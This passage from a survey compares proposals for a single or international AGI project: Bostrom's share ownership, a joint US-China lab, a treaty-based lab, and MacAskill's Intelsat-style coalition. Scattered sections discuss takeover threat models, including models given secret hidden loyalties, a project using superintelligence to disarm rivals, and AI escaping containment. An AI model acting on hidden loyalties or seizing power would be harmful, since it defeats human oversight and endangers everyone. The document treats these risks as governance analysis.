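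Hadshar and Davidson oppose a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have the skill and the incentive to expose each other's misconduct, and competition pushes them to sell good models cheaply. A single project could keep its best model for itself. Someone could more easily give that model a secret loyalty, since fewer outsiders could detect it, and a small group could more easily use the model in a coup. A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, suggests that if AI progress accelerated enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

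Rules could limit the danger. For example, they could restrict the project to safety testing and pre-training (the first large stage of training) and have it share its models with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last, because a government can reverse a policy more easily than it can get rid of competitors.

They conclude that centralising is "probably net bad", but that nobody should be confident either way. They expect the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement to matter more than the number of projects. Their conclusion also depends on how likely they think a catastrophe from misaligned AI is. They put the chance below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept their analysis of power and still prefer one project, if it made a pause more likely.

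They also reject the view that a merger is inevitable. Haydn Belfield expected rising costs to leave room for very few developers, but Hadshar and Davidson point out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. To stop one company from running away with the lead, governments could make it sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. ("Effective" compute allows for better methods as well as more chips.)

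### When several governments share control

Hadshar and Davidson had an American project in mind. Some of their arguments change if several governments run it:

| Issue | One American project | A project under several governments |
|---|---|---|
| Race between Western companies | Ends | Ends, if every member stops its own companies from competing |
| Race with China | Could ease or intensify | Ends only if China joins and keeps to the agreement |
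| Theft of the model | Fewer systems to protect, but a richer target | The same, with more countries' staff to vet |
| Abuse by one government | Easier than with several companies | Harder, if the other members have real power |
| Abuse by the project itself | No Western competitor to expose it | Worse if the ban is worldwide, since no competitor is left anywhere |
| Decisions | Probably slower than a company's | Probably slower still |

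William MacAskill makes the main argument for sharing control in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member would fear domination by the others and insist on checks. Also, few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so it is unlikely that most of a coalition's leaders would. If each leader independently had a one in ten chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five out of nine did would be less than 0.1%.

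That protection disappears if one country has most of the votes or physically controls the computers. Leaders also influence each other, so their ambitions are not fully independent. Still, the argument answers part of Hadshar and Davidson's main objection, since much of their worry was about a project that only the US government could restrain.

### Bostrom's alternative

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom had treated international collaboration as a remedy for racing. Eleven years later, Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposed leaving the work to companies and letting the whole world buy shares in them. The model has five elements:

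1. One or more companies develop AGI, and investors from many countries own them.
2. Governments make it harder for themselves to expropriate the companies.
3. The companies adopt stronger internal governance than usual.
4. They work under a government's rules for responsible AI development, perhaps in partnership with it.
5. Countries add international agreements as far as these are desirable and feasible.

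The model works with one company or several, and Bostrom does not say which is better. His worked example is a single American firm, "AGI Corp". Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Friendly governments would help the firm get ahead by subsidising it and restricting its competitors' access to chips, and the firm could buy those competitors. The US government could still block an unsafe product, but it would promise not to nationalise the firm or impose confiscatory taxes. Some of the firm's data centres would be abroad so that the US government could not easily seize them all. This arrangement resembles the 1946 rule on spreading plants among countries.

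Bostrom argues that share ownership is fairer than a nationalised American project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). A project that all Americans owned equally would have a worldwide coefficient of about 0.96, while he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership.

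The gap is small, and it has more to do with profit than control. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some 1,000. If founders held 1% of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else had ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and wants votes widely spread, but a company's existing owners would have good reason to prefer an arrangement that gives founders most of the votes.

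He compares open investment with three other models. He says open investment would suit the existing companies better than a new Manhattan Project would, need no massive government funding, and let the company and the government check each other. Rivals could also invest in the project instead of trying to sabotage it.

A CERN for AGI might be fairer and more acceptable to the great powers. But it would be slow to set up, and spying would be hard to prevent among staff from all over the world. It would not stop anyone else from building AGI unless countries also agreed to a ban, and Bostrom doubts they have the political will to do so.

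Intelsat is the closest of the three. This intergovernmental consortium built a satellite communications network and gave its members votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The Soviet Union set up a competing system anyway. Bostrom would admit private investors as well as governments, partly because powerful people who own shares have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

Bostrom's case is strongest if AGI is close. The companies already have the staff, computers and money, and they work under property law that courts have long enforced. A treaty organisation could take years to create, and no international body is publicly known to have run a frontier AI project. Bostrom calls his model "basically the status quo", which makes it easy to start but means it changes little.

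He says he is not strongly convinced of the proposal and admits several weaknesses. People in poor countries would have very little influence. The United States might restrict exports of the best AI, so China would probably continue with its own projects even if it owned shares. Ordinary regulation might be too slow for AI that improves very quickly, and governments would be tempted to nationalise a firm with enormous profits. The model is meant for the period before full superintelligence, and he leaves later arrangements open.

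Bostrom replies that critics should compare his model with options that governments might really choose. He suggests that if the United States and China were ever willing to close their own projects in favour of a joint one, they might accept a single American company instead. He concedes that China might refuse. That seems much more likely, because a Chinese shareholder would depend on American courts and the promises of future presidents, while a founding member of a joint laboratory could at least ask for its own inspectors, staff and computers.

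### Would a monopoly end the race?

Papers on AI racing largely agree that competition weakens safety precautions, according to the literature study *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They disagree mainly about whether cooperation can be credible and enforceable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the race to AGI as a game between two countries. In the version that supporters of racing have in mind, each country scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

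They think these scores are wrong and lower the score for mutual racing to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including war and loss of control. They also lower the score for racing alone to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. The loser could steal the model, sabotage the project or attack its data centres.

With the new scores, a country gains nothing by racing against one that holds back. But if the other country races, racing still scores 1 and holding back scores 0. (The scores only rank the outcomes.) Restraint can therefore last only while each side believes the other will hold back too. An exclusive project with inspections could give both sides a reason to believe this.

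A single AGI project could reduce racing between countries only after it exists. Until then, a country that expects to negotiate over votes, sites and profits has a reason to enter the talks with the best model and the most chips. Similarly, during the atomic energy talks of the 1940s, the United States kept building atomic bombs and the Soviet Union worked on its first.

The country that is behind may take the greatest risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a two-player game tended to choose unsafe development when they were losing. The game was short and simple, and this result came from exploratory analysis, so it is only weak evidence about governments.

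Supporters of a monopoly can answer that governments should agree on limits first and build the laboratory later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a global project as one condition for relaxing an existing agreement, with everyone outside the project still bound by the original limits. Countries could still rush before the limits begin, but the rush should be shorter because they can agree to stop without first settling who owns what. A monopoly would therefore move some of the race to the period before the treaty. That is still an improvement if the treaty comes before the most dangerous systems do, but not if the talks take as long as they did after 1946.

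### Is one site easier to defend?

A single project could spend more on security than any one company, and would probably get help from intelligence agencies. But if it had more employees and buildings than all the companies it replaced, spies might have more ways in. Stealing from it would also be worth more, so attacks might be more serious and begin earlier.

Hadshar and Davidson expect better security to stop many criminals and weaker states from stealing models, whereas China has the resources to respond by trying harder. So a merger would probably do more to keep dangerous models from spreading widely than to protect an American lead over China. Belfield thought an allied project would be less secure than a national one but more secure than the companies.

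Their alternative is several companies with strong security that the government provides or requires. This might work, but the companies' security would have to improve a lot. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that people generally placed the companies at two to three on RAND's five-level security scale, and that reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes.

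Keeping the whole project in one place also makes it easier to attack. A single missile strike could stop it, and a country that feared permanent domination might consider one. Joint ownership is the best protection, because a government is less likely to bomb a laboratory that it partly owns and that employs its own scientists. Countries outside the project would not have this reason to hold back.

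The 1946 consultants also wanted protections that did not depend on guards. They proposed spreading out the plants and keeping the Authority's stocks of bomb material small and, where practical, too diluted or denatured to use in a bomb. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they expected a seizure to give other countries an immediate and dramatic warning, with time to respond. An AI project could adopt the rule about location, but the other protections would be harder to reproduce because a thief could copy a working model without anyone noticing.

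### Would one project try fewer ideas?

Nobody knows which method will make very capable AI safe, if any will, so it helps to try several. If five projects each try a different method, and each method has an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67%.

The same arithmetic also supports having a single project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. If each of the five projects has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 41%. And if one project finds a safe method, nobody is safer until the others adopt it.

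A single project with several independent teams might get both advantages. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development, but recommends that such a project give each line of safety research its own team. The teams could merge if one approach looked especially promising.

She would also separate the people who measure risks from those who manage them. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Anyone who disagreed with a safety decision could dispute it anonymously through a formal process, with a representative speaking for them. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to refuse permission to train a new model.

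These measures could preserve much of the variety, but they would do less to replace outside criticism, because all the teams would depend on the same leaders for money, computers and promotion. A competing company can publish an embarrassing result without those leaders' permission.

The 1946 consultants worried about a similar problem, and tried to leave as much work as possible outside the Authority. For example, its large plants could have made radioactive isotopes for medicine and research, but *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed encouraging countries to make their own in small, safe reactors. The consultants expected the Authority's scientists to learn from people who did not work for it.

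The pre-training-only project that Hadshar and Davidson suggest follows the same principle. The monopoly would control only the most dangerous step, pre-training, while private companies and universities would study and adapt the models. This works only if adapting a model is less dangerous than pre-training it. Developers now add a large part of a model's ability after pre-training, so adaptation might need almost as much supervision.

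### Vetoes and takeovers

National vetoes are the usual safeguard against one country, or the project's own leaders, taking over. They can also stop a project from doing anything. If nine countries each have a veto and each independently approves 90% of proposals, only 39% of proposals will pass. If approval from any six countries is enough, about 99% will pass.

Bostrom describes a way to physically enforce such a vote. Each participating country would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would stop if too few messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold theirs to halt the project. He proposes this to protect foreign investors from the US government, but a joint laboratory could use it too.

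Different decisions need different rules. Members could make it easy to stop a training run and hard to release a new model, so that disagreement leads to caution. They would also need to limit how long a halt could last because, as Miles Brundage pointed out, a country with a secret programme might vote for delay while it caught up. Delay is also dangerous in an emergency. Bostrom compares a period of very fast AI progress to a military campaign, in which commanders must decide without waiting for new regulations. A small executive could be free to take defensive measures this way but still need the members' consent to release a model or change its goals.

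The 1946 consultants did not settle how to divide such decisions. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they expected disputes over which questions needed individual nations' approval, which could go to a body such as the Security Council, and which the Authority could decide alone. They wanted the Authority to recruit its staff from many countries. Baruch and Gromyko argued about a different use of the veto, to protect a country from punishment.

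A vote protects members only if the project has to obey it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single state that signed the agreement. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had that much power. Keys to the data centres would protect members better than voting rights alone, but not if somebody had already copied the model to other computers. Members would have to install and test the keys before the first large training run, while they could still leave and take their chips and staff with them.

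## 2025: Joint laboratories for the United States, China and their partners

In the dispute over a single American project, China was the competitor, but two other designs would include it. In one, published in 2025, the United States and China would jointly back the world's best laboratory and leave everyone else free to compete with it. The other, from 2024, would create a laboratory under a global treaty and make it illegal for anyone else to build what it builds. A 2025 paper examined how such a laboratory might work.

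### One company for two governments

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched recent American ones at reasoning, and many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued instead in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that both countries should want to call the race off. They reasoned that if the two are level, each has a serious chance of losing.

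The next month, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued for joint ownership in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They ruled out disarmament because a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up the science, medicine and wealth it would bring, whereas a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on something useful. They preferred sharing, since a model is code and the leader can give its rival a copy at almost no cost, letting the rival catch up at once. But neither government would believe the other's promise to share, because each could hand over an inferior model and keep the best one. If both governments owned the laboratory that makes the best models, they would not have to rely on such a promise.

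The articles' nuclear example is New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia limited their long-range weapons. Neither article mentions the 1946 plan, which is closer to the problem they address because it would have put plants with a valuable civilian use under international ownership instead of closing them.

Their laboratory would start as a merger of one leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek ("OpenSeek"). It would have an American and a Chinese chief executive, and the two governments would share control equally and take equal shares of the profits through tax. Both would put their AI investment into it so that it could offer the highest pay and have the most computing power in the world. It would train one base model and adapt a version of it to each country's politics and values.

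Finally, the two countries would get roughly equal shares of inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models. A country with 10,000 times less compute than its rival could run only one copy of the model for every 10,000 its rival ran.

Goldstein and Salib call this perhaps the most ambitious part. Abecassis and colleagues' count implies equal shares equivalent to 655,000 H100 chips each, so the United States would give up the equivalent of 424,000, or 39% of what it had. The count covers all AI computing power, not only the part that runs models. Washington was restricting China's access to such chips at the time.

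### Racing or joining

Goldstein and Salib compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts at the beginning, might reasonably run. If both start level and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

Some invented numbers show what the argument needs. Suppose a government scores dominating the world at 100, being dominated at 0 and sharing the lead at 70. Suppose also that any race has a 10% chance of ending in war or loss of control, which scores 0. If the government's chance of winning an otherwise safe race is *p*, racing is worth 0.9 × 100*p*, or 90*p*:

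| Chance of winning, as the government sees it | Value of racing | Value of joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 70 | Join |
| 70% | 63 | 70 | Join |
| 78% | 70 | 70 | No difference |
| 90% | 81 | 70 | Race |

On these numbers, a government should join unless it is quite confident of winning. But each government could believe it has a 90% chance of winning, even though at most one can be right, and then both would race.

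The argument is also weakest for whichever country is ahead. Goldstein and Salib conceded that the best publicly known Chinese model was still a generation behind the best American one. An American official who accepted their reasoning could therefore decide to race.

They also address the objection that an AI race has no finish line and that a longer lead may bring more than proportional gains. A country whose AI is 5% better than its rival's might be 5% more likely to win a war, while a 10% advantage might make it 20% more likely. They reply that this favours restraint between equals, because the first steps ahead are worth the least and the opponent can match them. That holds only if a small lead stays small. If better AI speeds up AI research, the first step may decide the race. For example, a 5% lead that doubles every six months reaches 40% in a year and a half.

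Sharing also removes a reason to attack. A country that expects its rival to gain permanent military supremacy may prefer a war now to a worse one later. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), mention a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to turn this threat into policy, with states sabotaging any rival's bid for dominance. With a joint laboratory, neither side would be making a separate bid for the other to sabotage.

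Equal access would not make the two countries safe from each other, though. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a scenario called "hypercompetition", in which rivals each have a superintelligence they can control. They expect very fast economic growth in that world but also a risk of "hyperwar", and they recommend arms-control agreements to keep AI out of key military decisions. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would help create that world, but their proposal includes no such agreement.

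### Where the argument depends on trust

A government that joins can still choose to race in secret. With the same numbers, suppose that a secret project overtakes the laboratory if it goes undetected, which is worth 100 to the government, and that detection restarts the race on even terms, worth 45 to each side. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 45*d* + 100(1 − *d*). This is less than 70, the value of honest membership, only if the government expects *d* to be above about 55%.

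An honest government can tolerate more doubt. If it thinks there is a chance *c* that its partner will cheat and get away with it, joining is worth 70(1 − *c*), which is better than an even race as long as *c* is below about 36%. The plan therefore requires inspection good enough to find a hidden project more than half the time, but it does not require friendship.

Goldstein and Salib think this is possible because the best systems will need large data centres that are hard to hide. They argue that DeepSeek's efficiency does not change that, since the same methods would produce a much better system on a bigger cluster. They add that the two governments need to know only about each other's best models, so what other laboratories do matters less if both governments are confident that the joint laboratory leads the world.

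That last step is circular, because nobody can be confident that the joint laboratory leads without knowing what the others have. Companies do not release everything they build, and counting chips does not reveal whether somebody has found a better method. Goldstein and Salib cite the New START inspections as a precedent but admit that these have broken down. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

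The laboratory could also lose its lead without anyone cheating, because it would have no legal monopoly. Goldstein and Salib name four American companies at the frontier, and the merger would absorb one of them. If another then built a better model, the United States would have the advantage that the laboratory was supposed to prevent, and China could not tell whether the US government had planned it. The US government could make the company share its model, buy the company, or forbid it to train such a large model. The design does not ban rivals, but the promise to both governments is hard to keep without a ban or something close to it.

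The governments could also be suspicious of each other inside the laboratory. Each would run military and intelligence systems on a model that the other's engineers had helped to train, and would want to be sure nobody had given it a hidden loyalty. Each could also keep training its own version in private, so two countries starting with the same base model could end up with very unequal systems.

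Goldstein and Salib end with the Geneva summit of 1985, where Reagan asked Gorbachev whether their countries could unite against an alien invasion, and Gorbachev said they could. Gorbachev was less trusting a year later at Reykjavík, when Reagan offered to share missile defence technology.

Some people doubt that any design could produce enough trust. Haydn Belfield had already rejected a project shared with China for fear of theft. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that geopolitical rivals cannot trust mutual limits on military capabilities at all. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of past security agreements, is less pessimistic about China's interest. It describes early signs that Chinese leaders recognised global security risks from AI and might consider an international approach.

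A smaller start might help. ITIF's *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) recommends joint safety research, incident reporting and red-team testing (having experts attack a system to find its faults), none of which needs common laws. The forum post *Towards mutually assured cooperation* suggests milestones that become stronger until no rational government finds secret development attractive. Joint testing would let the two sides learn how far they can rely on each other before either hands over anything valuable, though it would not stop them from racing in the meantime.

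### A laboratory inside a treaty

The second design comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who directs its work on global AI risks, was a lead author of the 2024 discussion paper on a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, in which the laboratory is one of five institutions. The centre relies on law, whereas Goldstein and Salib rely on their laboratory being the best.

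A framework convention is a treaty in which countries first agree on aims and principles and then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems. The Centre would begin with a protocol on AI safety that sorts systems by the risk they pose to the whole world:

| Risk to global public safety | Who may develop the system |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone, subject to national law |
| Manageable | Licensed developers who meet common standards |
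| Tolerable | Only the joint laboratory |
| Unacceptable | Nobody, until safety methods improve |

A scientific commission would estimate the risks, and a political council would decide how much risk to accept. The laboratory would need the council's permission, given on an agency's advice, to develop or run a third-tier system. The expected benefits to the world would have to justify doing so. The laboratory would also do safety research for everyone. Member states would have to forbid unacceptable systems on their territory and admit inspectors.

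The scope of the laboratory's monopoly would change with the technology. If AI advanced slowly and researchers learned to control it, few or no models would fall in the third tier, and ordinary companies could do nearly everything. With almost nothing to do, the laboratory would struggle to keep good scientists and might not be ready when it was needed. If AI advanced quickly and control methods did not, most frontier work would move into the laboratory, and even the laboratory would hold back from the most powerful systems. The 1946 consultants also expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move in both directions.

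The tiers depend on knowing how risky a model is before anyone builds it. The Centre admits that the methods for this are at an early stage, and proposes using the most conservative of a reasonable range of estimates. For frontier AI, that range is very wide. If one respected group puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 20%, the rule would require using the 20% estimate, and probably not even the laboratory would be allowed to build the system. The rule would in effect ban such systems for as long as experts disagreed.

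The Centre mentions nuclear power stations as one guide to how much risk to accept. Regulators typically require the yearly chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below one in 10,000. That standard would be far too loose for an accident that could kill everyone. With about eight billion people alive, a one in 10,000 chance of extinction each year means 800,000 expected deaths a year.

The Centre wants the convention quickly and chose this kind of treaty because countries can agree on principles before they settle the hard questions. Such treaties have a mixed record. Governments signed a convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and its first protocol two years later, but the first protocol to the climate convention, signed in 1992, took effect only in 2005. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, would put research before regulation, arguing that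 AI is still too young to regulate and that an international research body has the best chance of finding out what the risks are. The Centre would presumably reply that research alone does not stop anyone from building a dangerous system in the meantime.

### Lessons from dangerous viruses

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) examines the design of a joint laboratory on its own, rather than as part of a larger treaty. It considers a future in which countries have become willing to coordinate ambitiously on AI safety. It discusses why governments might then choose a joint laboratory, how it compares with a national "AGI Manhattan Project", what it would do, who would govern it, and how it would guard its secrets and respond to emergencies. The paper also covers the laboratory's limits and the research still to be done.

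A successful national project could leave one country in sole control of a superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call such a country a "hyperpower" and see a risk of global tyranny. A joint laboratory would have to answer to several governments, but a national project has the practical advantage of needing only one government's agreement.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues base their governance and operating rules on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the highest of four grades of containment. Staff there handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed cabinets or pressurised suits, filters clean the air, and materials are sterilised before they leave. The comparison suggests that an AI laboratory should get approval before each dangerous experiment and assume that any system might escape. Hausenloy and colleagues had used the same model for MAGIC in 2023, noting that researchers at the Level 4 laboratory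 in Wuhan worked in separate groups.

Wuhan also shows the risk of letting one government control a laboratory. Investigators convened by the World Health Organization have not settled whether the COVID-19 virus escaped from a laboratory in the city, partly because China did not give them the records they asked for. In a joint laboratory, each member would have its own staff inside, so it would not have to ask the host government for records.

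A virus laboratory can sterilise its waste and publish its findings without infecting anyone. The parallel fails for an AI laboratory because its purpose is to send out information, and the danger also lies in information. A training method that fits on one page could let somebody rebuild the model elsewhere.

Most Level 4 laboratories are also national, and no world body limits how many a country may build. The exception is the smallpox virus, which only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have been authorised to keep since the 1980s. The World Health Organization inspects both and reviews their research. This arrangement is much closer to an exclusive project than Level 4 practice in general is. It came about after vaccination had wiped out the disease, when the virus had little economic value and most countries were happy to give up their samples.

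The contingency plans cover how the laboratory would detect and respond to global security threats from advanced AI. Its lead over other developers would give it early warning. If it trained models with 100 times as much compute as licensed developers could use, and efficiency rose sixfold each year, it could discover a dangerous ability about two and a half years before they did. Governments could use that time to strengthen their defences or lower the compute limit. The warning would be much shorter if the laboratory's methods leaked.

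### Who would give up a lead

The Centre's 2024 paper cites nuclear energy and non-proliferation as partial models but does not mention the 1946 plan. Its laboratory is nevertheless much closer to that plan than Goldstein and Salib's is:

| Feature of the 1946 Authority | Goldstein and Salib | Centre for International Governance Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Nations and citizens lose the right to do dangerous work | Dropped | Kept, for systems above the licensing limit |
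| An international body owns and runs that work | Only in its own laboratory, under two governments | Kept |
| It controls the raw material from the mine onwards | Dropped, though the two countries divide inference compute | Weakened to licensing and monitoring of computing power |
| Safe work stays in national and private hands, under licence | Outsiders may do dangerous work too, without a licence from the laboratory | Kept, with no licence for the lowest risks |
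| It does its own research, including dangerous research | Kept | Kept, except for the highest risks |
| Plants and stockpiles are spread among countries | Partly kept, through the equal division of inference compute | Dropped in favour of one facility |
| The leading state hands over knowledge and plants in stages | Changed; knowledge goes first, in a merger | Left open |

The Centre differs from the 1946 plan in a way the fifth row doesn't show. The consultants wanted the Authority to study atomic explosives, but the Centre would ban the most dangerous AI even in the laboratory. This is presumably because researchers can study a bomb design without building the bomb, whereas training a dangerous model in order to study it already creates the danger.

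On the seventh feature, Goldstein and Salib almost reverse the order of the 1946 plan, under which the United States would share the knowledge of how to build the bomb last. OpenSeek would begin by merging staff, knowledge and intellectual property, and they count leaks between researchers as a benefit. If the partnership collapsed after a year, the United States could take back its chips but not what its engineers had told their Chinese colleagues. It would be safer for the leading country to start with inspections, then share computing, and share its best training methods only once the laboratory was working. China would have reason to object to that order, because it would be opening its data centres to Americans in return for a promise. Henry Wallace thought Baruch was asking much the same of the Soviet Union.

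The Centre does not say what would happen to a company that already had a model in the third tier when the protocol took effect, or whether the company would have to give the laboratory its weights. It suggests that a core group of countries could adopt the protocol first and that everyone should join eventually. If the core group included the United States but not China, the leading country would restrict its companies before its main rival had promised anything.

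Cass-Beggs and da Mota reported on a workshop that the Centre held with the Canadian government in March 2025, where about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry discussed such futures. They recommend that no one develop AGI until the risk has been judged tolerable through a legitimate process. They also recommend that, if the leading AI powers will not cooperate, other governments lay the foundations for an agreement those powers could join later. Countries without frontier companies have little to lose by doing this, because they have no lead to give up.

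## January 2026: "Intelsat for AGI", a monopoly held by a coalition

Goldstein and Salib wanted the United States and China to share ownership of the world's best AI laboratory equally. The philosopher William MacAskill (2026), in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, asked much less of the United States. It would have most of the votes, and its allies could block it only on a few important decisions. Members would ban everyone in their countries from building AGI outside the project. The design first appeared on 26 January in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), with a draft treaty in plain English.

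The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal is the centre of a seven-part collection, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of which is unfinished work that the researchers do not plan to continue. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong, but he wanted a concrete plan to exist in case some event suddenly made governments interested in one.

He defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If anyone disputed whether a system qualified, a committee of experts would decide.

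### Nine founders and one project

Five of the nine founders are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, are home to essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill concedes that this group is unjust to most of the world's people, but he thinks the realistic alternative may be one country deciding everything.

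Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but would not be a founder, because its presence might keep China out. It could invest later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization, perhaps at a discount in return for chip factories. China could also join later. MacAskill left China out of the founding group because he assumed Washington would refuse to include it.

Members would forbid training runs above 10^27 FLOP unless the project approved them and could check that the new model could not automate much of AI research. The ban targets that ability because an AI that improves AI could make progress too fast for anyone to manage. Another note in the series argues that a project should hold back only the most dangerous abilities and encourage helpful ones, such as forecasting, though its author is unsure whether developers can separate the two.

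The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and own what they built. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than any that would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He wants the project to have a long enough lead that it can slow down later, once AI systems can do much of the safety research. If the coalition broke up halfway, this plan would be riskier than MAGIC's cautious start, because the members would be left with larger models and no agreement.

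Countries that stayed out could still be "in good standing" if they verifiably trained nothing above the threshold without permission and did not attack members, including by cyberattack. They would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

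The draft treaty reserves the right to buy advanced chips, meaning the H100 or better, for members. A non-member like Brazil could therefore obey every rule and still be unable to buy even the H100, which went on sale in 2022. Forethought does not say who would verify that non-members were complying.

### What Intelsat was

Intelsat began in 1964, when the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement to own a satellite network together. An American company, COMSAT, managed it and hired other companies to build the satellites. Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the system. The United States started with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required 12.5% on top of the American votes, so the United States needed support from at least some Europeans. In 1973 a permanent agreement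 capped the American share at 40%. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts this history and credits the project with reaching global coverage in five years.

Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes accept partners it does not strictly need, but it is weaker evidence about AGI. The United States wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and could hardly do so by imposing a network on them. The Soviet Union's rival system stayed small and threatened nobody, whereas a single rival AGI project could defeat the purpose of the one MacAskill proposes. Intelsat also gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data, which would be reckless with technology that could help someone build a weapon.

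### Why a coalition of democracies

MacAskill thinks most of the gains come from two things: a monopoly on AGI, and a check that stops the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Forethought gives the main reason for the second in *AGI and World Government*. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose instructions and values it follows. The obvious choice is to give the project's own board the final say.
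2. If AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the project might gain an enormous advantage over everyone else. It could automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone from building a competitor.
3. The project would then decide what happened to the world. It might hand power back, but nobody could make it do so.

Anyone who takes this seriously has reason to want a board that could govern tolerably well. Companies' boards exist to look after shareholders, and a government would probably seize a company that powerful anyway. A single government might turn authoritarian. If several governments shared control, the others could resist one that did. Each country's share of the votes should be fixed in advance, since a country might otherwise vote itself into power by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement should also be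 temporary, so that people can design a better one later with AI's help.

The note argues for a coalition of democracies rather than a body of all countries, partly because the United States would never accept the latter. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. It also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from there to all eight billion people multiplies it by only 80. This is a good argument against dictatorship, but it would not satisfy the billions of people left out.

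A coalition also makes the feared outcome, a world government, more likely in one respect. Other countries could restrain a purely American project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A consortium that included the chip suppliers would face fewer such threats. Its members would be accepting that added risk to make it less likely that one person controls such a government.

The series proposes a plan in case no project exists when AI progress suddenly speeds up. Once AI passed certain agreed levels of ability, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very short compared with the two years it took to get from the American law that started the Intelsat process to an interim agreement, even though that involved a small group of friendly countries and far less was at stake.

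MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software would lead to fairly modest acceleration, and that companies will solve alignment because customers want AI that does what they ask. Both would weaken the case for such an unusual institution. He also worried from the start about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrating so much power.

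### Counting the votes

Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, and votes would follow equity:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Only if the buyer is a country |

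Most decisions need a simple majority, so Washington would win them alone. Nobody could pass anything against it, because everyone else together has 48%.

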